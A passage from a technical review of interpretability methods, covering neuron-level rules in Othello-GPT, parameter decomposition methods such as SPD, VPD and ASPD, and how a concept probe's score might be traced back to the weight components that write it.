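The rule is therefore "if a player has just filled A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as yours". It includes no check that the move has trapped the discs below A4. In the seven games where the rule misfires, the probe's output settles on the right answer somewhere between layers 1 and 4. The components that make this correction aren't identified in the notes.

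The check on B4 uses another neuron, L0N377. When a player fills A4 while B4 is empty, L0N377 fires and prevents L1N421 from firing. If B4 is already occupied, three attention heads pass on that information and keep L0N377 from firing, so L1N421 can fire. The model must have a similar check for C4, but the notes don't trace it.

L1N421 accounts for about 37% of the change in the probe's reading of C4, and the move on A4 accounts for about 60% of that neuron's activation, so the rule explains only 20% to 25% of the change. Two other neurons, which also mark squares below A4 as "yours", supply another 30% of the MLP's contribution. These figures come from direct attribution, and the notes include no test of what happens without L1N421.

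### Evidence for many separate rules

L1N421's rule applies to only one part of the board, and the model doesn't have a copy of it for each of the other columns. This suggests that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local rules, each often right but sometimes wrong. The reversals between layers are consistent with this, since conflicting rules would switch the model's representation of a square back and forth until the majority outweighed the rest.

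There is broader evidence from the later layers, where neurons use the board to find legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, such as the diagonal that neuron 1393 reads. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each serve a single move detect 75% of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases detected, and 1 is perfect.)

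Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by training a decision tree for each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no tests of the board and the latest move. A tree might test whether D1 is yours and then whether C0 is empty. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variance in activation.

To test these descriptions, they chose two patterns for each square, either of which would make it a legal move. They set the neurons matched to the first pattern to zero, then compared positions containing only the first pattern with control positions containing only the second. If the descriptions are right, the move should become much less likely in the first group.

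| Effect of the ablation on the move | First pattern, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | First pattern, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons matter more for their own patterns. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as 5 to 10 times as strong as in the control, but this holds only on the strictest measures and after excluding 12 central squares where the results were poor. The average drop in probability was about twice as large as in the control. In about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other components must also support it.

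Most of these results concern neurons that read the board state. A neuron can respond to a change on the board without writing that change to the residual stream. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons that best detect a flip on G2. The output weights indicate that two of these neurons write "G2 is yours" and the other two do something else.

### Do single neurons flip discs?

Maar tested the separate-rules account directly for flips and got a negative result. He had found neurons that seemed to handle complete flips. One, L1N1411, responds when a new disc on F5, G6 or H7 traps a diagonal line that ends at C2, and marks D3 as flipped and "yours". He defined a rule for every combination of end square, direction and number of trapped discs, and used 10,000 games to find the neurons that respond to each.

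For each move, he then kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set all the others in the MLP to their average activations. If the kept neurons compute the flips, the output of the probe for flipped squares should have changed much as it did in the intact model. Instead, keeping them worked no better than averaging every neuron, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that the test left much of the MLP intact. L1N1411 did pass when he tested it on the example that had led him to it.

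Maar calls this mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out interpretable rules. He tested only one kind of rule and says his code may have contained a bug. The test was also demanding, because the chosen neurons had to produce the flip by themselves. L1N421 supplies only about 37% of the change in its example, so keeping only that neuron might not have been enough, even though its rule is real.

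The two sets of results are therefore compatible if a typical flip depends on many neurons with overlapping, partly reliable rules. The evidence that each flip has its own neuron is much weaker. Singh and colleagues accept that trees fitted to one neuron at a time can miss computations that groups of neurons or attention heads carry out together. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) uses sparse transcoders instead of neurons, replacing the MLPs of a 6 × 6 Othello model with little loss in legal-move accuracy.

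### Why language models may be harder

Othello gives researchers a complete list of the concepts that matter, with perfect labels, so they can calculate that the board accounts for 64% of a neuron's input weights. No such list exists for a language model, so a low cosine with a toxicity probe could mean that the neuron writes something else or that the probe poorly matches the model's own concept. Researchers began with the wrong labels even in Othello, which has only two colours, and finding the right ones for deception or harmful intent could be far more difficult.

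The task also encourages an unusually tidy representation. Legal moves depend entirely on the board, so training favors using about a quarter of the model's stream for the board state. Othello-GPT is large for such a simple game and has room for many separate neurons, whereas a language model has to fit far more concepts into its weights. The first step of the trace is simple because each Othello move is a single token that names a square, while in text a concept such as toxicity often depends on a whole phrase.

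Training data makes a difference even within Othello. Li and colleagues trained the same architecture on about 110,000 championship games. The model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and their best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which a championship-trained model predicted a move after one opening but not after another opening that led to the same board. The championship data was both far smaller and less random, so we can't tell which difference mattered more. But like the championship games, ordinary text comes from people acting with a purpose, and many possible combinations of concepts are rare or absent in it.

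## Can splitting weight matrices into components identify the writer?

Splitting a weight matrix into simple parts shows exactly how much each part adds to a probe's score, but every matrix can be split in many ways, and which parts count as the writers depends on the split. Methods that learn a split from data have recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks and found interpretable parts in a small language model. In the language model, however, two runs of the same method produce write directions that only partly match.

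### Why heads and neurons may be the wrong units

Direct attribution divides a score among heads and neurons because these are the architecture's built-in parts, but the network's computations may be organized differently. Toxicity in GPT-2 and disc flips in Othello-GPT both seem to depend on many neurons, and one neuron can serve several unrelated purposes. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out that describing a network neuron by neuron is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that the individual neurons have mixed meanings.

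A toy network shows the problem. It has 50 neurons but was trained to compute 100 functions, each of which takes a number x and returns x + ReLU(x). If each neuron computed only one function, half the functions would have no neuron. The trained network does better by using several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. Any list of the neurons that produce one function's output therefore includes neurons that also help compute other functions.

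Parameter decomposition learns the parts instead of taking them from the architecture. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of weight components, usually of rank one:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

As in SVD, each v is a read direction and each u is a write direction (so v is not a value vector here). SVD gives one such split, and neurons give another, because an MLP's output matrix is the sum of each value vector times a unit vector that picks out its neuron. In parameter decomposition, the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns. The components are trained so that they sum to the original weights, only a few are needed for any one input, and each is as simple as possible.

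### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

The method that Braun and colleagues introduced, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long vector. Each component is a vector of the same length, so it can span every layer. Training minimises three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
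- The minimality loss uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for the output on a given input. APD keeps only the k components that matter most, runs the network with their sum as its weights, and penalises any difference from the original output.
- The simplicity loss penalises the singular values of the matrices in each active component, which favours matrices of low rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on a small network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its first matrix has two rows and five columns, and each column is the write direction of one feature. A correct decomposition therefore has five components, but SVD would give at most two. APD found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, though they were about 11% too short. In the network with 100 functions, APD learned a component for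 each function, but some components also handled part of a second function.

The method was hard to use on larger networks. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and the results were very sensitive to that choice. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition and causal importance

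In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) try to fix these problems. Their method, SPD, splits each matrix separately into rank-one components, which need far less memory. Because these components are simple by construction, SPD doesn't need a simplicity loss, which they blame for making APD's components too short.

SPD also replaces the gradients and the fixed k with a learned causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1 that predicts how much of a weight component can be ablated on a given input without changing the network's output. A component has to stay as it is if g is 1, while removing all or any part of it should make no difference if g is 0. A tiny network attached to each component computes g from the dot product v·x.

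During training, SPD multiplies each component by a random number m between g and 1:

m = g + (1 − g)r

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each component. A component with g = 0.3, for example, gets a multiplier anywhere from 0.3 to 1. There are four losses. One is APD's faithfulness loss. Another penalises any change in the output when all the matrices use their random multipliers at once, and a third does the same for one layer at a time. The last is the sum of gᵖ over all components, for a fixed power p, which pushes the importances towards zero. Together they drive g down until removing any more of a component would change the output.

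On the five-feature network, SPD's components had an average cosine of 1.000 with the true columns and were less than 1% shorter. SPD also worked on networks where APD had failed, including one that spreads its functions over three MLPs. However, results for the networks with several MLPs varied with the random seed.

In the network with 100 functions, APD and SPD both split the MLP's input matrix into one component per function, but they disagreed about the output matrix, which does the writing. APD found about 100 components there, roughly one per function. SPD found 50, all of which were needed whichever function was in use. Bushnaq and colleagues regard these 50 as a single block of rank 50 and attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k. If they are right, the output matrix contains no separate writer for each function, and the functions differ only in how the input matrix activates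 the neurons.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers by letting a component's importance depend on the other tokens in the text. They decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model needed 96 weight components to complete them. In the first MLP, two components were active only on Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's components made the right sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the other. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the components seem to be used only to get from the athlete to the sport.

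### Adversarial parameter decomposition

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presented the first decomposition of a whole language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's losses on importance and on random ablation but makes three changes.

VPD's main change is how it tests unimportant components. With thousands of components, random multipliers rarely produce the most damaging combination. VPD therefore also uses gradients to search for the multipliers that change the output most, within the limits set by g, and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

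VPD also increases the penalty per token for components that are needed often. In SPD, one component needed on 100 tokens gets the same penalty as two each needed on 50. VPD multiplies the penalty by log₂(1 + n), where n is roughly the number of tokens in the batch that need the component. The single component's penalty is then about 666 and the pair's total is about 567, which favors splitting. This makes training less likely to merge two unrelated jobs into one component, which Bushnaq and colleagues had seen happen when one job used positive values of v·x and the other negative values. In a trace from a probe, a merged component would give a single write direction two meanings.

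Finally, VPD tracks the remainder R, which is the original matrix minus the sum of its components. A fifth loss keeps R small, and the ablation losses require that R can always be removed.

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into components, allowing up to 38,912, of which training used 9,972. The model needed an average of 205 components at each token. Its cross-entropy on ordinary text was 2.71 originally, 2.72 with all the components but no remainder, and 2.94 with only the components whose importance was above zero. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the components labelled unimportant still matter to some extent.

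Some components perform tasks that the model spreads over several attention heads. Every query and key component in the second layer has weight in more than one head. The interaction between one query component and one key component directs attention to recent tokens, and removing it eliminated this attention in every head that had much of it. A search through individual heads would have found only parts of this mechanism.

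The decomposition also identified writers for particular predictions. In one test, the model had to close an angle bracket and gave the right token a probability of 0.547. Two components of MLP output matrices contributed most. Ablating them one at a time lowered the probability to 0.158 and 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols. This suggests that these two components write the type of bracket needed, while other components write the more general information that something needs closing.

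The number of components needed for the prediction depends on how strict the test is. When Bushnaq and colleagues completely removed all the other components, 14 were enough. Those 14 failed once an adversary could partly restore the removed components, and a set chosen to withstand such an adversary had 158.

### A weight component's share of a probe's score

None of these methods starts from a probe, but connecting them to one takes a single line of algebra. Suppose that a matrix W writes Wx to the residual stream and a probe with direction w reads the result. Replacing W with the sum of its components gives

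w·(Wx) = (w·u₁)(v₁·x) + (w·u₂)(v₂·x) + …

Each component's exact share of the score is therefore the product of w·u and v·x. As with a neuron, w·u depends only on the probe and the weights, while v·x depends on the input. If the components leave a remainder R, it contributes w·(Rx), which is just as easy to compute and is the part of the score that the decomposition misses.

The matrix [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.8]] from the discussion of SVD has an insult component with v = (1, 0) and u = (1, 0), and a threat component with v = (0, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8). For a toxicity probe w = (1, 1), w·u is 1 for the insult component and 1.4 for the threat component. On the input (2, 3), the insult component contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and the threat component contributes 1.4 × 3 = 4.2. The total, 6.2, equals the result of applying the probe to the matrix's output, (3.8, 2.4).

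To explain the gap between inputs with and without the concept, we replace x with the difference between the two average inputs. The formula also splits the pull-back Wᵀw into one piece, (w·u)v, for each component. In the example, the pull-back (1, 1.4) is the sum of (1, 0) from the insult component and (0, 1.4) from the threat component.

Only the output matrices of the attention blocks and MLPs, 8 of the 24 matrices in the decomposed language model, write directly to the residual stream. For an MLP's output matrix, x is the list of neuron activations, so the read direction is a pattern across neurons. Finding what causes that pattern requires tracing further back through the MLP's nonlinearity, with the usual approximations.

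Causal importance gives a condition for when each component is active, based on whether the component matters for the model's output. But a probe's score can depend on components that don't matter for the output. In the earlier example, a report quotes a piece of harassment and continues with "removed". A component that writes toxicity there may have no effect on the next word, in which case its importance should be 0 even if it supplies most of the probe's score. Removing all the components with zero importance could then wipe out the score while leaving the output intact. One remedy would be to ignore causal importance and rank components by their exact shares. Another would be to train a second importance function that has to preserve the probe's score instead of the output.

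No published study appears to have combined a parameter decomposition with a trained concept probe, so this use of the formula is untested. The algebra holds for any probe, but nobody has shown that a few weight components account for most of a real probe's score, or that a second decomposition of the same model would give similar shares.

### One matrix, two answers

The second of these doubts is the more serious. Consider the 2×2 identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, and a probe with w = (1, 0). One can split the matrix along the axes:

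[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

One can equally well split it along the diagonals:

[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

All four parts have rank one, and both sums are exact. The table gives each part's share of the probe's score on three inputs.

| Input | Score | Axis split: part along (1, 0) | Axis split: part along (0, 1) | Diagonal split: part along (1, 1) | Diagonal split: part along (1, −1) |
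|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Which part counts as the writer depends on how the matrix is split. In the axis split, one part writes along the probe direction and the other does not. In the diagonal split, both parts write along it equally strongly, and their contributions cancel on the input (0, 1).

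This ambiguity affects any matrix of rank two or more, including LoRA adapters. Requiring the parts to sum to the weights does not remove it.

The total contribution of a group of components is more stable than the individual shares. If two decompositions contain groups that add up to the same matrix P, both groups contribute w·(Px), however each one divides P. In the example, the group's total on the input (1, 0) is 1 in either split. When several components are always active together, reporting their combined share is therefore safer than picking out the largest.

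### How far sparsity settles the choice

Requiring few components per input can break the tie. If every input lies along one of the axes, the axis split needs one component per input and the diagonal split needs two, so training should favour the axis split. The reverse holds if the inputs lie along the diagonals. If both coordinates vary freely, each split needs two components on nearly every input, so the requirement favours neither.

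The 2025 paper on SPD by Bushnaq and colleagues includes a test very close to this. They inserted a 2×2 identity matrix into the middle of the five-feature network, where the features point to the corners of a pentagon. SPD correctly found two components for it, but sparsity only narrows down their directions. Suppose one feature is present at a time. A component is unnecessary for a feature only if its read direction is perpendicular to that feature, and a read direction can be perpendicular to only one of the five. The sparsest splits therefore make each component unnecessary for a different feature, and there are ten equally good ways to choose the two features. The two write directions then point along the chosen features, so a probe for any one feature would exactly match a write direction in only four of the ten splits.

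With five components, one matrix ffᵀ for each feature f, each input would need only one, because ffᵀ passes a feature f of length 1 on unchanged. But the five matrices add up to 2.5 times the identity instead of the identity. A decomposition could hide this error by adding −1.5 times the identity as filler and marking it as never needed. The sum would then be correct, and so would the output after removing everything except the one relevant component.

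Random and adversarial multipliers rule out this trick because they keep switching part of the filler and the other four components back on, which changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) make the same point with an extreme case. One could invent a separate component for every training example and add filler to correct the sum, which would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about the network. The requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination rules this out.

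The correct components of a language model are unknown, so researchers compare separate runs. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD twice with different random seeds and matched each component with the most similar one from the other run. The average cosine was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. The average for whole rank-one matrices was 0.28, and grouping components into clusters raised it only to 0.32, although they had not tuned the clustering carefully. Transcoders trained as usual to reproduce each MLP's output matched much better, at 0.81. When trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, they matched at only 0.44, so the instability may come largely from training on the final output.

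Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this difference between runs matters, since a network may have a range of equally valid decompositions. It matters a good deal for identifying which weights write a probe's direction, because a probe that pointed exactly along a typical write direction from one run would have a cosine of only about 0.5 with the closest match in the other.

Agreement seems to improve when the decomposition covers less of the model's behavior. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed the same model for just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds agreed strongly, especially on the read directions. Of the 77 components, 69 also had a close match when they decomposed the model for one prompt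 at a time.

Training on the two prompts alone would not have been enough, because activations from a few prompts fill only a small part of the space, and the components' directions outside that part are arbitrary. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore trained on ordinary text as well, and put everything the two prompts don't use into the remainder. They also make this criticism of the earlier work on two sports sentences. To trace a probe this way, a researcher could use the labelled examples of the concept as the target.

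Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested the write directions with an experiment that the decomposition had not been trained to pass. In a larger, 12-layer model, they took one component specific to the prompt "import numpy as" and one specific to "import pandas as", then swapped their write directions and left their read directions unchanged. The model then completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", and its predictions on other text hardly changed. This is strong evidence that these components write the answers. But they tried only two pairs of components, and a short memorised phrase is a much easier target than a concept such as deception.

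### Should the components have to sum to the weights?

The main argument for the requirement is that any selection of the components is then a set of weights the original network could have. Ablating a component edits the model itself, and the components' shares of a probe's score add up to the model's actual score. A trace through transcoders, by contrast, explains the score of a substitute model.

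Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with transcoders trained on the original model's activations. When each transcoder received those activations, the best transcoders raised the cross-entropy by only 0.18. When each received activations already altered by the transcoders before it, the cross-entropy rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's components raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition, so they were less accurate than the best transcoders on the original activations but far more accurate otherwise.

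VPD was also less prone than transcoders to producing ever narrower parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (counted slightly differently from the figure above). Transcoders used nearly all the features available to them.

One objection is that showing the components add up to the original weights proves very little, since SVD and the filler trick also satisfy this requirement. The evidence must come mostly from the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, which VPD meets only in part. After 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means they are identical. It rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that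 requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from nearly inactive parts of the network, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

Redundancy is another difficulty. If two components have the same effect and either is sufficient, training can mark one as unneeded, and Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that their method may then move it into the remainder. If that component writes the probe direction, a list of important components would omit it. It would still appear in the exact shares as a large contribution from the remainder, provided the researcher computes that term.

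VPD also takes a lot of computation. Its network for predicting causal importance has over 500 million parameters, going by its published dimensions, about eight times as many as the model it analyses. Vigouroux and Sharkey used targeting to extract the 1,638 components that the same model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. Even so, their 12-layer model is only about the size of GPT-2 Small. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone aren't enough to determine which components a model actually uses. They drop VPD's losses on the weights and on ablation, and instead tie each component to an activation feature.

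## Does it help to tie weight components to activation features?

Tying weight components to activation features makes them easier to interpret and edit, at least in the three language models where researchers have tried it. Researchers can also use these ties to trace a probe to the weights, by identifying which activation features the probe responds to and then finding the weights that write those features. Nobody appears to have done both steps with a trained probe. This method also misses any part of the probe's concept that the features don't capture.

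### From a probe to features

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation h from a few active features and leaves an error ε:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + ε

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is the direction in which the decoder writes it. (The sum leaves out a constant.) Taking the dot product with a probe direction splits the probe's score in the same way:

w·h = a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + … + w·ε

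This is direct attribution applied to features instead of heads and neurons. The list is fairly short because often only a few dozen features are active at a token.

Writing the vector w itself as a sum of decoder directions is riskier, because a probe is a filter and decoder directions are patterns. Suppose the insult feature has the direction (1, 0) and the threat feature has (0.6, 0.8). The probe that detects only insults is w = (0.8, −0.6), which equals 1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8). Threats have no effect on this probe's score, because w · (0.6, 0.8) = 0, but the coefficient of −0.75 could be misread as meaning that they lower it.

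Another option is to train a new probe on the feature activations a₁, a₂ and so on, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty sets most weights to zero and leaves a short list of features that a researcher can inspect or delete. However, the list shows which features the new probe uses, and the original may use different information. If two features are usually active together, training may also keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily.

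### Rebuilding a probe from ten activations

Leask and Al Moubayed do without a learned dictionary. They rebuild a probe direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations, while maintaining its performance:

w = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c₁₀h₁₀

The score of a new activation h is then the sum of cᵢ(hᵢ·h), which compares h with ten stored examples. A researcher can read the ten texts to see what those examples are.

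Many ordinary probes are already weighted sums of activations. The mean difference is one by definition. A logistic probe with a penalty of ½λ(w·w) is another, because setting the gradient of its training loss to zero gives

w = (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if example i has the concept and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probe's prediction. But these sums can run over thousands of examples, which is too many to read.

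A probe in this form is also easier to move to another model. Suppose w = 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, 1) are the activations of two stored texts. Then w = (2, −1), and the input (3, 1) scores 5. If fine-tuning rotates the whole space by 90°, the input becomes (−1, 3), and its score under the old probe is −5. Running the stored texts through the new model gives h₁ = (0, 1) and h₂ = (−1, 0), so the rebuilt probe is 2h₁ − h₂ = (1, 2), and the input scores 5 again.

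Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are unaffected by any affine transformation, which can stretch and shift the space as well as rotate it. (Stretching would change plain dot products, like those in this example.) They also find that when a probe transfers badly from a base model to its fine-tuned version, simple affine transformations are sometimes part of the reason. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), a related method, builds on an earlier proposal that the angles between activations stay the same across models even when the activations themselves differ.

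Stored activations are less useful than features for tracing a probe to weights. Each activation contains everything the model wrote to it while processing a text, including the text's topic and grammar, so the ten examples don't isolate the directions that carry the concept.

### How ASPD links features to weights

The second step requires a link between features and weights. Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which Cao and colleagues at the University of Florida introduced in September 2026, learns activation features and weight components together. Like earlier methods, it splits a weight matrix into rank-one components uvᵀ and gives each one a gate g that determines when it is active. But in ASPD, each component shares its gate with an activation feature.

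The method starts from two definitions:

- The **write effect** of a component on a feature is the amount by which the feature's activation falls when the component is removed. If the activation drops from 3 to 1, the write effect is 2.
- The **read effect** of a feature on a component is the amount by which the component's gate falls when the feature is removed.

Ideally, training would push most of these effects to zero, so that each component reads or writes only a few features. But with 36,864 features and as many components, this would require testing about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. ASPD instead uses an encoder that turns the residual stream r at each token into a sparse code. The code has one entry per component, and an average of 32 entries are non-zero. The value of entry c is the activation of feature c, and component c is on whenever that value is positive.

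Two losses train the system:

- The activation loss, ‖r − r̂‖², requires the features to rebuild the residual stream, as in a sparse autoencoder.
- The internal loss, ‖y − ŷ‖², requires the active components to reproduce the matrix's output y = Wx, where ŷ is the sum of (v·x)u over the active components.

The matrix [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.8]] from earlier has an insult component and a threat component. It maps the input (2, 0.1) to (2.06, 0.08). If only the insult feature is active, the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the internal loss is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. A toxicity probe with w = (1, 1) gives the true output a score of 2.14. The insult component accounts for 2 of this, and the remaining 0.14 is reconstruction error.

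The internal loss applies directly at the matrix, whereas adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) learns partly from changes in the model's final output. Cao and colleagues argue that this local loss makes ASPD easier to use on deep models.

The shared code guarantees that a component and its feature are active on the same tokens, but not that the component changes the feature. For an attention block's output matrix, the encoder reads the stream just after the block, so the component may have helped to write the feature. For an MLP, the encoder reads the stream before the block, so the feature describes the MLP's input. To find out what an MLP component writes, a researcher still has to examine its write direction.

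### Transcoders as a special case

A transcoder normally replaces a whole MLP with a sum of sparse features:

ReLU(e₁·x)d₁ + ReLU(e₂·x)d₂ + …

Each term is a rank-one component with read direction e and write direction d, and its gate opens when e·x is positive. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is therefore a special case of their formula, without the activation loss. They also train transcoders on single weight matrices for comparison.

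In a transcoder, the read direction determines both whether a component is active and how much it writes. ASPD separates the two. If the read direction is v = (1, −1) and the input is x = (1, 3), then v·x is −2, so a transcoder component would be off, but an ASPD component whose gate is open would write −2u. An ASPD component can therefore raise a probe's score on one input and lower it on another.

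Neither method requires the components to sum to the original weights. The five matrices ffᵀ from the earlier pentagon example would therefore satisfy ASPD's losses, although they add up to 2.5 times the correct matrix. The components' shares of a probe's score add up to w·ŷ instead of w·y, so a researcher should also report the difference between the two.

### How ASPD compares with VPD

Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 Small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They ran three main tests, using a separately trained sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output for the second and third:

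1. For the intruder score, a language model sees four texts on which a component fires and one from another component, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing gives 0.2.
2. For the matching score, they find the output feature that each component affects most, and a language model rates how similar the two are in meaning, from 1 to 3. The score is the average rating minus the average for random pairs.
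3. For the editing test, they choose an output feature, delete the 1 to 50 components with the largest estimated effects on it, and measure what share of the total change in feature activations falls on the chosen feature. They call this share localisation and compare it with that of random deletions.

| Measure | Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder score | ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
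| Intruder score | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder score | VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Matching score | ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Matching score | Transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Matching score | VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Localisation | ASPD | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.053 |
| Localisation | Transcoder | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| Localisation | VPD | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Localisation relative to random edits | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
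| Localisation relative to random edits | Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Localisation relative to random edits | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD beats VPD on every measure, but the intruder score is the weakest evidence in its favor. The score depends on when a component is active, and an ASPD component is active when its feature is active. Features from sparse autoencoders tend to be interpretable, so ASPD components score well largely because they are tied to these features, whatever their read and write directions are.

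The matching score, which is more informative about the weights, is only 0.30 ± 0.11 on Gemma. A judge that moved about 15% of pairs from "different" to "similar" would produce the same score. So the texts that activate a component are often a poor guide to what it writes. Some mismatch is legitimate, though, because a component can turn one kind of information into another. In GPT-2, Cao and colleagues traced a path from features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox to a component that writes to features for news in general.

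The editing test comes closest to tracing a probe. Cao and colleagues rank components by the dot product of the feature's encoder direction with u, multiplied by the average of v·x over the tokens where the feature is active, counting v·x as zero wherever the component is off. An encoder direction is a filter, like a probe, so this is the formula for a component's share of a probe's score, with the encoder direction in place of the probe. The components selected this way affect their targets more selectively than random components do.

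But the edits are far from precise. Even on Qwen, only 5.3% of the change from ASPD's edits falls on the target feature. That share would be about 3% if an edit changed each of the 32 or so features active at a token equally. The share is low partly because the average includes edits that delete as many as 50 components.

The figure of 6.7 also exaggerates ASPD's lead over transcoders, whose ratio is 2.5. The two methods have almost the same localisation score (0.053 for ASPD and 0.050 for transcoders). The ratios differ mainly because random edits scored lower with ASPD (about 0.008) than with transcoders (about 0.020).

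The test also measures changes only on tokens where the target feature is active, but deleting a component removes uvᵀ from the weights at every token, including those where its gate was closed. VPD trains its components so that removing them is harmless when they are inactive. ASPD does not, and this test would miss most of the resulting damage on those tokens.

The comparison with VPD has further weaknesses. Cao and colleagues ran VPD with the same loss coefficients for all three models. On Gemma, the sets of tokens that activated VPD's components had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD, which suggests that training had not made the components properly sparse. Counting a component as active only when its importance exceeded 0.1 raised VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, but left it at 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Automatically adjusting the sparsity penalty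 didn't help either. VPD is evidently hard to apply to larger models, but better tuning might improve its results. The three matrices were also of different types, so we can't tell how much of the difference between models comes from size.

Adding VPD's losses to a transcoder made most results worse. On Qwen, requiring the components to sum to the weights lowered the intruder score from 0.60 to 0.36, and requiring robustness to random ablation lowered it to 0.22. Cao and colleagues still think the second requirement is valuable because it should let researchers edit components independently. They don't report whether separate training runs of ASPD find the same components, so it is unclear whether activation features solve the problem of non-unique decompositions.

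### Recovering a known circuit

Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, which gave 442,368 components. They used it to study how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved, so they knew which heads to examine.

To connect components in different layers, they compute an interaction score:

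average of [g₂ × g₁ × (v₁·x)] × (u₁·v₂)

The average measures how much the first component writes when the second is active, and u₁·v₂ measures how well the second can read that output. The score leaves out the normalisation between layers.

In the resulting trace, a head in layer 3 detects that "John" is a repeated name, and a head in layer 5 detects that part of a sequence is repeating. Both feed into components of a layer-8 head, and these components respond more strongly to the second mention of a name. The layer-8 head then influences later heads that determine which name the model predicts. Deleting one query component and one key component from the layer-8 head greatly weakened its attention to the second "John", which is good causal evidence for the layer-8 stage.

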